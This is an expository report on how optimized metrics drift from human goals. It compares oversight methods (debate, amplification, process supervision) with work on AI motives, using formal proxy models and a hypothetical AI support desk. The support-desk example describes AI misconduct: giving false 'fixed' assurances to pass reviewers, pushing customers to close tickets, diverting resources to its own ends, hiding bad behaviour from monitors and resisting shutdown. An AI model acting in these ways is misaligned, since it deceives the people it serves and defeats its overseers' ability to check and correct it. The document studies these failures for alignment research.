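# What Better Oversight and Better AI Motives Leave Unfixed When Metrics Drift from Human Goals

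## Three sources of metric drift and two families of remedy

Metric drift is a growing gap between a score that someone is optimizing and the goal that the score stands for. A police force ordered to cut reported crime may end up with fewer reports but just as much crime. This old pattern is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. AI systems make the problem worse because they are very good at raising scores. Researchers have proposed two families of remedy. One improves verification, so that people can judge work they could not judge unaided. The other, motive work, is research on what an AI system is trying to do. Either could succeed completely and still leave some drift, and how much remains depends on what caused it.

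In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described a future in which machine learning makes people far better at getting "what we can measure" but does much less for everything else. In his first example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob find out whether he should vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to measure whether his vote helped create the society he wants. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime.

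Reported crime is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. Good policing lowers it, but so does hiding police failures or pressing people to drop their complaints. A system that searches through a huge number of strategies will find both good and bad ones, and the score does not distinguish between them. Christiano expects people to notice this and patch their proxies for a while, until the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning and is also done by trial and error. His post makes its argument through a story and contains no data. Theorists have proved versions of the mechanism under stated assumptions, but whether it ends in a lasting loss of human control is a separate dispute.

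The story also allows for quite different causes. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, imagines a police chief who knows that a predictive algorithm produces a perverse result but keeps it because dropping it would raise reported crime and hurt the chief's career. Better information would help a chief who was unaware of the problem, but not this one.

### One support desk, three sources of drift

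Suppose a software company hands its customer support to an AI system. The company is the principal, meaning the person or organization on whose behalf the AI acts. It scores the AI on quarterly renewals, the share of customers who extend their subscriptions each quarter. Renewals rise, but customers are worse off. There are at least three possible explanations for this.

In one case, the drift comes from the managers' preferences. They want renewals this quarter, and the AI finds that it can get them by making cancellation tedious and offering discounts in return for a two-year lock-in. The managers read the transcripts, understand what the AI is doing and are pleased. The results match what they want today, so the metric has drifted only by some other standard, such as what the customers want, or what the managers would want if they thought harder about the year when the lock-ins expire.

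The drift could instead come from the difficulty of verification. The managers want customers whose problems get solved, but they measure renewals because nobody can read half a million conversations or check the technical diagnosis in each. The AI finds that a confident explanation of a fault wins nearly as many renewals as a repair. The managers would be appalled, but they cannot tell the explanations from the repairs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a similar case. An agent that maximizes user-reported satisfaction, a seemingly good proxy for long-term benefit to society, may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

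The source can also be the AI's motive. The company trained the AI on renewals, but in the training data nearly every renewal followed a conversation that the customer had marked as closed, and the AI ended up pursuing closed conversations. When a new release starts to destroy customers' files, the AI talks customers who need an engineer into closing their tickets. Renewals will eventually fall too, so the AI fails even by the company's own score, but the score doesn't drop until after the harm is done. The second half of Christiano's post describes a darker variant, in which a system cares about its own influence. Such a system would also score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence, and its renewals would look excellent until it no longer needed them.

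### The diagnostic test

One way to tell the three stories apart is to ask whether the managers would still approve if they learned everything the AI did and all its consequences. If they would, the source is preference. If they would object but could not have known at the time, the source is verification. If the AI departed from the objective the company trained it on, the source is motive.

The test needs care because, as Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, nobody can observe intentions directly and people find them easy to reconstruct after the fact. Once something has gone badly, almost any outcome can pass for "unintended". He compares this with negligence law, where a court judges an act by what someone could have known at the time, and he wants the target fixed in advance. For the support desk, that means holding the managers to what they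 said they wanted before the AI went live. Doing so also helps with what Großmann calls "performative target shift", in which an AI system changes the preferences by which people later judge it. Managers who have spent two years reading the AI's cheerful renewal reports may come to think that renewals are the goal. If they were asked only then, they would approve, and a failure of verification would be wrongly classed as a matter of preference.

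The principal's approval also doesn't show that the principal is wrong. Clarke had offered biased predictive policing as an example of short-term incentives. In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked whether a person with full power and a long view would choose higher crime, higher costs and only human bias over lower crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm. Clarke granted the point, but added that the comparison should include the risk that one such algorithm becomes entrenched or sets a precedent for others. So knowing that the principal would still approve lets us locate the source of a gap, but we still need an argument that the gap is bad.

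The test also leaves some cases unclear. The managers might object even though they had access to the complaint log all along. This case doesn't fit neatly under preference or verification, because they may have avoided the log in a way that shows what they want, or they may have been too busy to read it.

Other cases fit more than one answer. Suppose the AI tells customers a fault is fixed when it is not, and the company trained it on both renewals and staff ratings of sample transcripts. The staff cannot see that the fault persists, which suggests a verification problem. But the false assurances earned both renewals and good ratings, so the AI may be pursuing the combined score, as intended, or only trying to write messages that get past reviewers. Either aim would produce the same behavior in every conversation the company has on file. When the truth comes out, the managers also disagree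 about whether the outcome was bad, with half of them angry and the other half pointing to the good quarter.

Existing definitions do not fix the test here. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind research agenda, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. One of its examples is an AI whose confident answers withstand human scrutiny even though the AI knows they are wrong. That example puts a motive problem and a verification problem under one label. By contrast, the lock-ins that the managers like would not count as misalignment, because the company intends them. Christiano concedes that there is no clear line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. For mixed cases, it is more useful to ask which remedy would have stopped the harm,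 though sometimes either would have.

### Verification: debate, amplification and process supervision

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker overseer judge the work of a more capable AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains that these methods are increasingly needed because current training methods depend on human feedback, and AI systems are taking on tasks that people cannot evaluate.

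*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest between two AIs in front of a human judge. Both agents see a question and each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Each agent tries only to win. In the paper's example about choosing a holiday, one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to consider every possible holiday, because each agent has an incentive to raise the fact that most damages its rival's case. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. At the support desk, a second AI would point to the server log in which the "fixed"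 fault keeps appearing.

In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, hands these to copies of the current AI and combines the answers. For example, a manager who wants to know whether the AI served a customer well could ask what the fault was, whether the log shows it again the following week, and whether the customer understood the lock-in. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team of a human H and several copies of an AI system X, and they train X to predict the team's answers. At the start X answers at random, so the team is no better than the person alone. As X learns, the team improves too, so the answers X learns to predict stay slightly better than its own. The experiments used five toy computing problems and put a hand-written algorithm in the person's place, so they did not test whether people can split up messy real questions.

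Process supervision rewards the steps of the work as well as its result. A company that trains only on results rewards the AI for a renewal no matter how the AI got it. Under process supervision, a reviewer would score whether the AI looked up the account, reproduced the fault and told the customer truthfully what was still broken. This catches tricks that raise renewals through a bad step, if the reviewer can recognize the step as bad. Another worry arises when the steps are the AI's own reasoning. Shah and colleagues caution against using a monitor as a training signal, because the AI may learn to hide bad behavior instead of dropping it.

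All three methods take their standards from the person who judges. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes debate and amplification as ways of using AI to amplify the signal from human judgment. If the judge thinks that a lock-in is good service, a well-run debate will identify the best lock-in. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no external objective and that a "good" answer is defined only by how the person combines the subanswers, which usually takes value judgments as well as facts. A reviewer's list of good steps also depends on the reviewer's own standards.

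The judge's wishes can also distort their view of the facts. Irving and colleagues worry that people believe whatever they want to hear, and managers with a bonus at stake might plausibly do so. Even a correct verdict may not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* distinguishes honesty about the claim being judged from the safety of the whole exchange, because a debater can frame true evidence to push the judge toward a chosen interpretation. The managers could learn correctly that the AI had failed to fix a particular fault, but come away believing that such failures are rare.

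It is unclear how much even perfect verification would fix. Shah and colleagues set a very ambitious target, a signal as good as one from a human overseer who understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit on the right decision. A manager with unlimited time to reflect might turn against the lock-ins, in which case verification would also address preference drift. But the working methods are less ambitious and reduce hard questions to easier ones that people, as they are, can hopefully answer. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and they suggest modeling the bias and correcting for it. To do that, someone would have to decide whether the managers' fondness for a good quarter is a bias or a preference.

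### Motive work: inner and outer alignment, and interpretability

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the terms *inner* and *outer alignment*. Training searches for a network that does well on some objective, called the base objective. The resulting network may itself search for outputs that do well on a second objective, which no programmer wrote down. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the network's own objective and the base objective. The paper illustrates the inner gap with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training score is the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and some red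 objects, the two objectives would lead it to different places.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) demonstrated failures of this kind in several deep learning systems. They stress that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal even when its designers specified the right one. At the support desk, the wrong goal would be closing tickets.

Some AI systems may not be trying to do anything. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for an object that would, though the cap itself does no searching. If a network is like the cap, talk of its motives is only shorthand for a pattern in its behavior.

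The inner and outer gaps do not correspond exactly to the three sources of drift. Whether renewals are an outer-aligned objective depends on what the managers want. If they want loyal customers and chose renewals for lack of a better measure, there is an outer gap. If they want renewals themselves, there is no outer gap, but that does not make the customers any better off.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network, rather than how the network behaves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) says its long-term aim is to detect and modify misaligned goals before deployment. Shah and colleagues hope that it could expose a system that passes its tests while pursuing something else, and that it could show whether an AI's explanation of an answer matches the reasoning that produced it. They also want to give such findings to human overseers,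 which would make interpretability a verification tool as well. In April 2025 they judged the field too young for any of these uses. If the field matured, the company in the mixed case above could check whether its system aims at renewals or at getting past the reviewers. That could settle part of the case, but examining the system would not show anything about the managers who enjoyed their quarter.

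### What "good motives" can mean

How much drift would remain after improving AI motives depends on what "good motives" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets for an AI system, and finds significant differences between them.

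The most modest meaning of "good motives" is inner alignment, in which the AI holds the objective its developers trained it on. A support AI with good motives in this sense pursues quarterly renewals without being distracted by closed tickets, and it will write the lock-ins and the false assurances as long as they work. Gabriel recalls an agent trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, which faithfully pursued that score by looping in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Achieving inner alignment removes motive drift but leaves the other two sources of drift unchanged.

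A second meaning is that the AI wants what the principal now wants. This would also remove most of the verification drift. If the managers want solved problems, an AI that shared this wish would have no reason to exploit their inability to check, and would send them the server log without being asked. Some verification drift would remain where the AI is itself mistaken about the facts. The lock-ins would also remain, because the managers like them.

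Developers would also have to find out what the principal wants, and the usual evidence is what people choose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences inferred from choices may be underspecified, misinformed or harmful, and that a person can click on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for values but should not be the target. On that view, an AI trained to satisfy the managers' choices is still optimizing a proxy.

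In the most demanding of the three meanings, the AI wants what the principal would want after reflecting with more information, time and care. Replacing a person's present judgment with this improved one is called reflective idealization. Only this meaning gives the AI a reason to resist the lock-ins, and only if the managers would reject them on reflection. A manager who expects to change jobs in the spring could still favor the quarter's results after a year of thought. An AI that acts on what the managers would conclude, against their instructions, is also disobeying them, and they may be unable to tell its better judgment from a malfunction.

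The reflection is also still the principal's own. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates an AI system, from social alignment, with the goals of society, including everyone the system affects. The support desk affects customers, but they do not operate it. A company could be well informed, patient and entirely clear about what it values, and still prefer that customers find it hard to leave.

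## Formal models of optimizing an incomplete measure

A company that scores its support desk on renewals leaves most of what it wants out of the score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a small mathematical model to study when such an omission does harm. In the model, a human can change the world only through a robot and can tell the robot only part of what matters.

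### Why the unmentioned features fall to their minimum

The model describes the world as a list of L numbers, one for each feature the human cares about. At the support desk these might be renewals, repaired faults and honest explanations. True utility and cost both rise when any feature rises, and a state of the world is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Each feature also has a minimum value. The human can only write down a proxy that depends on J of the features, where J is smaller than L. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

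Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four features, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. The highest possible true utility is 20, with each feature at 5. If no feature can fall below zero, maximizing the proxy brings its two features to about 7.1 each and leaves the other two at zero, for a true utility of about 14.1. True utility also eventually declines if the proxy contains any other pair of features.

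The general result has a short proof. Suppose the robot has settled in a state that maximizes the proxy, and some feature the proxy omits is still above its minimum.

1. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy does not depend on it, so the proxy stays the same.
2. Every feature adds to cost, so the cost has now dropped below the limit and there is something left to spend.
3. Spend it on a feature that the proxy does include. The proxy goes up.

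But this contradicts the assumption that the proxy was already at its maximum, so every unmentioned feature must have been at its minimum.

The proof requires that the features compete for the same resources and that the optimization run to its end. If repairing faults were itself the most efficient way to win renewals, cutting repairs would free no resources for winning them, and step 2 would fail. The robot doesn't have to be hostile or use a particular optimization method, and the result holds however much the human cares about the missing features.

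### When the fall does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an unmentioned feature at its floor is not always a loss, so their main theorem adds a condition called compactness. The condition holds if, for every utility level u, the set of states that meet the cost limit and have true utility of at least u is closed and bounded. This set is defined without regard to the floors. Roughly, the condition means that changing the features further and further in any one direction eventually exceeds the cost limit or brings true utility below u. Diminishing returns usually have this effect, because each further unit of a feature adds less utility for its cost. Given compactness, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, as long as the floor under an unmentioned feature is low enough.

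In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the result about unmentioned features but thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, and the possible states are those where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Each extra point of a feature doubles that feature's share of the 20 units, so a lopsided state uses more units than an even one with the same utility. The best state splits the units evenly, with 2^x and 2^y both equal to 10. Then x and y are both about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64.

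Now let the proxy be x alone. From the state (4, 2), which uses the whole budget, the robot will give up both points of y to gain about a quarter of a point of x. Keeping y at 0 still uses 2^0 = 1 unit, so the robot puts the other 19 units into x. This raises x to about 4.25, which is also what the state is worth.

Whether the robot has done harm depends on where it started. Maximizing x leaves true utility at 4.25, where the floor under y stops it from falling further. That is worse than a start at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but slightly better than a start at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases, which is Neth's first objection. The theorem shows that true utility would fall without limit if the floors were low enough, but they may not be.

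He also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, even though proxies can fail in a world where things can only get so bad. To show this, he replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states as the old one did, so the best state is the same and maximizing x still ends in the same corner, but compactness no longer holds. The condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for harm.

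Neth proposes two replacements. The first, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy sends every unmentioned feature to its floor, so it can never reach a best state. The example satisfies Minimal Balance because y is 3.32 at the optimum, and maximizing x alone falls 2.40 short of that optimum. The shortfall is the same from any starting point, including (2, 2), where maximizing the proxy helps. We can therefore conclude from Minimal Balance that the principal ends up worse off than in the ideal case, but not whether the principal would have done better to do nothing.

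If *Actual Balance* holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave things worse than doing nothing would. The condition holds if some feature the proxy omits starts above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. The best state with y at zero is worth 4.25, so a start at (3, 3) satisfies the condition and a start at (2, 2) does not. When x and y start equal, each must be above about 2.12.

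Both conditions require less of the utility function than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it amounts to saying that every state the robot could end up in is worse than the start. Neth defends it on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, which is plausible for some starting points and not for others. For example, a support desk with good engineers has a lot to lose if repairs stop, while one that never repaired anything might do better under almost any score.

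Neither condition determines when the harm begins. The start at (3, 3) uses only 16 of the 20 units. A robot that spends the spare 4 units first will raise x to 3.58 without changing y, which raises true utility to 6.58, almost the maximum. The robot then starts cutting y, and true utility falls to 4.25. Another robot might cut y from the first step. A manager who saw only the early part of the first robot's path would have good reason to think the proxy was working.

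### Changing the proxy or stopping in time

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is to make the robot hold fixed every feature the proxy leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, and in Neth's example the robot stops at 6.58. Another is for the human to give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals, built from the features that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. Each step raises true utility if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates. Without the assumption about waste, the worst case is so bad that the safest policy is to switch the robot off at once. Combining the two remedies works best. If each new proxy covers the features that currently add the most and the least utility for the resources they use, and the robot holds all the others fixed, the process converges on the state the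 human likes best.

Neth replies that people used a proxy because they lacked the measurements that this assumes. To know which features matter most, the human has to measure them and their effect on true utility. Holding a feature fixed also requires someone to be able to tell whether it has changed.

His own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", requires less, because the human only needs to know whether true utility is going up or down. The human lets the AI optimize the proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stops it, looks for a better proxy and starts again. This doesn't guarantee reaching the best state, and true utility may fall from the start. Neth also doubts that people can always tell which way true utility is moving, because some effects arrive late and some changes have nothing to do with the optimization. The AI might also resist being switched off.

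Late effects are the most serious of these problems if the damage is permanent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimize. The paper also argues that a system without such a limit would slip out of human control. Unlike the claim about the turning point, this argument assumes that capable agents tend to protect themselves and resist correction.

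Updating the proxy and stopping in time both require someone to see what the proxy leaves out. Better verification is supposed to make that possible. What would happen if verification succeeded completely?

### Adding a short-sighted principal and a disloyal AI

The following extension of Neth's example is original to this report. Let x be what the company gets this quarter and y what it gets later, with true utility still x + y. Suppose verification now works perfectly, so the company can score the AI on both. But the managers give y only one tenth the weight of x, so the AI maximizes x + 0.1y. At the maximum, the last unit of budget adds the same amount to the score whether it goes to x or y, so x receives ten times as much of the budget as y, or about 18.18 units against 1.82. This gives x = 4.18 and y = 0.86, for a true utility of 5.05. That is better than the 4.25 from maximizing x alone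 but still below the starting value of 6.

We can add the AI's motives to the model by assuming that it diverts 4 of the 20 units to its own ends and uses the other 16 as the company wishes. The table shows the final value of x + y in each case, starting from (3, 3), where x + y is 6.

| What the AI maximizes | AI uses all 20 units for the company | AI diverts 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| x only, because nobody can check y | 4.25 | 3.91 |
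| x + 0.1y, both checkable, short-sighted principal | 5.05 | 4.40 |
| x + y, both checkable, equal weights | 6.64 | 6.00 |

The case with a value of 3.91 includes all three sources of drift. If motive work alone succeeds and the AI stops diverting resources, the value rises by 0.34 to 4.25. If verification alone succeeds, it rises by 0.50 to 4.40. If both succeed, it rises by 1.14 to 5.05. This is more than the two separate gains combined, because the 4 recovered units are worth more when the AI can spread them over two features. Even with both remedies working perfectly, the company ends up worse off than it started, and the remaining gap of 1.60 to the optimum is due entirely to the managers' weights.

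In this model, work on the AI's motives achieves only inner alignment. An AI that pursued what the managers would want on reflection could reach 6.64 if that reflection led them to weigh the two features equally.

The managers would not notice a problem. By their own weighting, value rises all the way from 3.30 at the start to 4.27 at (4.18, 0.86), so a rule to stop when things get worse would never apply. They would also have little reason to add verification. Starting from the worst case in the table, verification alone adds only 0.01 by their weighting, while ending the diversion adds 0.34. By the standard of x + y, verification is more valuable than ending the diversion.

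These results depend heavily on the numbers and on some less visible choices, the most important of which is the standard used to score each case. Someone who thinks later benefits deserve only a tenth of the weight would score every case by x + 0.1y, and by that standard the managers' preferences cause no drift.

The size of the discount also matters. If the managers gave y a quarter of the weight of x, the AI would settle at (4, 2), which is worth exactly as much as the starting point. With any larger weight, up to equal weight, verification would leave the company better off than before. With a weight below one nineteenth, the AI would let y fall to zero even though everyone could see it, and verification would achieve nothing. Surveys and experiments are needed to measure how steeply real principals discount the future.

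The figure of 4 diverted units is just as arbitrary. An AI working for a principal with equal weights would have to divert about 8.5 units to do as much damage as the managers' one-tenth weighting does. An AI that sought influence for its own sake might divert far more, in which case work on AI motives would matter most.

Neglecting y does harm in this model because the limit on x and y is curved. Under a straight-line limit such as x + y ≤ 5, the corner (5, 0) is worth as much as any other point on the line, so maximizing x alone loses nothing. The curve also means that a slightly wrong weight does only slight damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a contrasting example, in which a tiny error in the proxy causes a severe failure. The proxy assigns a small reward to a stepping stone on the way to the real goal. Moving on to the goal earns a large reward but requires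 the AI to spend a long time elsewhere, so the highest average score comes from staying on the stepping stone forever.

Finally, the table assumes that once both features are checkable, training gives them exactly the weights the managers chose. Training experiments can test whether trained systems instead favor the goal that is easier to check.

### Stronger rewards and honest agents

Apart from the diversion of 4 units, which is a kind of theft, nothing in the table requires dishonesty. Economists had reached a similar conclusion about human workers long before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills that standardized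 tests measure.

In the model, an agent divides attention among several tasks and, apart from pay, cares only about the total attention required. The agent enjoys working up to a point, so a fixed wage still gets some work done. In one example, a contractor remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor is courteous and careful, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. If the owner offers any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts every hour into speed, because time spent on care earns nothing extra. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and is willing to do as the owner asks. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

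The distortion would remain even if everyone were honest. The contractor with a bonus has deceived nobody and has done what the contract paid for. Some people do also cheat, such as a South Carolina teacher, mentioned by Holmstrom and Milgrom, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test.

This result assumes that the tasks compete for attention. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, a stronger reward for teaching basic skills encourages both. The proof about unmentioned features similarly assumes that every feature uses up some of a shared budget.

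The paper also offers remedies other than weakening the reward. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the first set don't draw effort away from the second. Tasks can't always be split this way, because a worker who produces output also determines its quality. An employer can also forbid outside activities, and should forbid more of them when performance is harder to measure. The same idea would apply to the AI that diverts resources. If a company let it spend resources only on open support tickets, the diversion would stop regardless of the AI's motives, but the managers' weights would stay the same.

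Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to trained AI systems. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality. The evaluation score drives a share λ of its behavior, and goals it has adopted from the principal drive the rest. Let w be the weight the principal thinks a dimension deserves, and r its weight in the evaluation. The agent acts as if a measured dimension had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one had weight (1 − λ)w. If λ is above zero, the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured dimensions.

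Measuring a dimension may not help much if the score gives it too little weight. When λ is one half, an unmeasured dimension gets 50 percent of the weight it deserves. If the company starts to measure it but gives it only a tenth of its proper weight in the score, the figure rises only to 55 percent. The second row of the table above shows the same effect.

Wang and Huang also claim that better evaluation and better internal goals are complements, each making the other more valuable. Their formula implies the opposite when the AI's goals are nearly right. If λ is zero, the agent gives every dimension its proper weight however little the company measures, so better evaluation adds nothing. The two remedies do reinforce each other in the table, but there a loyal AI merely follows the score, so the score still has to include y.

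Another result is that if the evaluation budget for an AI system grows only in proportion to the number of tools the system uses, it covers a shrinking share of what can go wrong. Each tool can go wrong by itself, and many pairs can go wrong together, as when one tool's output is a bad input for another. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190.

A single judge might be able to score the whole piece of work without checking each pair separately, if the score changes when any of the features changes. Wang and Huang argue that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves the others uncontrolled. But in Neth's example x + y is also a single number, and an AI that maximizes it reaches the best state. Debate and amplification aim for a judgment that likewise depends on every feature.

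## Proofs about debate and amplification, and what they assume about the judge

Debate and amplification are meant to give a manager the verdict they would reach by reading everything, without having to read it all. The argument that they can do this rests on proofs from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

### Settling a large computation with one check

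Irving and colleagues use counting primes to explain the idea. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to split her count, and she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob points to the upper half, which contains only two primes, 11 and 13. Alice splits that too, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the last four numbers. Two splits later, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 times 5.

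Each split halves the range, so about 30 splits would settle a count over a billion numbers. The judge only has to add, and to test a single number. If Alice had said six, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and Bob would have had no false number to point to, so her best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

For the general theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If it checks an answer proposed by one AI, it can handle the larger class NP. Each further round of argument and counterargument extends the range, and debates with polynomially many statements cover PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. One example is perfect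 play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because they do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

Amplification can in theory solve the same problems as debate, because PSPACE is also the class of problems solvable by polynomially deep recursion. To count the primes in a range, a person would add the counts that copies of the AI give for its two halves. Those counts would come from counts for quarters, then eighths, and so on down to single numbers. The total depends on every branch, so one copy's miscount can make it wrong, and in the basic version nobody has an incentive to find the mistake. Debate follows a single branch, chosen by the debater who gains from exposing an error. It also works when good subquestions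 are too hard for a person to think of, because Bob finds them. Irving and colleagues suggest giving amplification the same advantage by training the AI that asks the subquestions to catch errors by the AI that answers them.

### Human judgment as an oracle

The PSPACE theorem treats the judge as an algorithm, but nobody has code that computes a person's opinion of a contract or a piece of customer service. An honest debater might also need an infeasible amount of computation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses both problems. It defines a debate as doubly efficient if the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the verifier needs far less.

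In their model, a task is a set of instructions, M, that sometimes calls for a human judgment. An oracle supplies these judgments. It is a black box that answers questions with yes or no. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions tell the AI to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws and run a statistical analysis on the rest. The oracle judges whether a study has a clear flaw.

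Some well-known theorems about how a single powerful prover can convince a weak verifier no longer hold when the computation can consult an arbitrary black box, or oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this by making two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to protocols with one prover, on the grounds that two AIs may not be equally able and that both may be untruthful.

In the simplest protocol, debater A writes out the whole computation, including the answer a person would give wherever the instructions call for judgment. Debater B names one line as wrong. The verifier checks only that line, and asks a human only if the line records a human judgment. B can question separate copies of A that cannot communicate, which makes it hard for A to change its account partway through. The number of questions for humans stays the same however long the computation is.

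People disagree, so in a more realistic protocol the oracle answers at random, with some probability of yes for each question.

1. A states the probability that the next entry in the computation is a yes. For example, A may say that three quarters of raters would find a flaw in a particular study.
2. The debaters produce a random number between 0 and 1 together. Each gets a number from a separate copy of the other, and they add the two and drop any whole part, so that neither can steer the result.
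3. If the random number is no larger than A's probability, the entry is a yes. Otherwise it is a no.
4. B may stop the debate and claim that A's latest probability is wrong. The verifier then puts that question to many human raters, and B wins if their share of yes answers is too far from A's figure.
5. If B never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict.

This protocol needs an extra condition because small errors can compound. Suppose a contract passes only if a rater approves each of its 1,000 sentences. If each sentence has a 99.9 percent chance of approval, the contract passes 37 percent of the time. At 99.8 percent, it passes only 14 percent of the time. A could change the outcome by misstating every probability by a tenth of a percentage point, without making any single step look wrong.

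Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the instructions to be K-Lipschitz: if the probability of each human judgment shifts by no more than some amount, the probability of the final verdict shifts by at most K times that amount. The conclusion must not depend on tiny differences in many separate judgments. K is about 1,000 for the contract, and 1 for instructions that pick one sentence at random and report a rater's opinion of it. The contract check becomes much more stable if several raters vote on each sentence, provided they clearly favor one answer each time.

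The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute depends on K, not on the length of the computation, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the amount of human judgment constant when K is fixed. That constant can still be very large. When K is 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million answers per dispute.

If the stability condition holds, the honest debater wins with probability at least three fifths, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that probability. The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may overestimate what AI systems can do.

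### Flaws that neither debater can find

The audit works only if A can write the computation in a form that people can judge line by line. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this form may be far too long for any AI to produce, even when a version that AIs can judge is short. In that case, the debaters have to go back to splitting the question into subquestions and following one branch.

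Splitting a question into parts leads to the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano raised in *Debate update* as an objection to their own work on debate. A dishonest debater splits the question so that one of the answers is false, but neither debater can feasibly work out which one.

Testing whether a number is prime shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, but it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. She argues that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it, then splits that range in half and says that neither half contains a divisor. One of these claims is false. Bob can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but no known fast method finds its divisors, so he can't tell which half to challenge. He would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row to reach the divisor.

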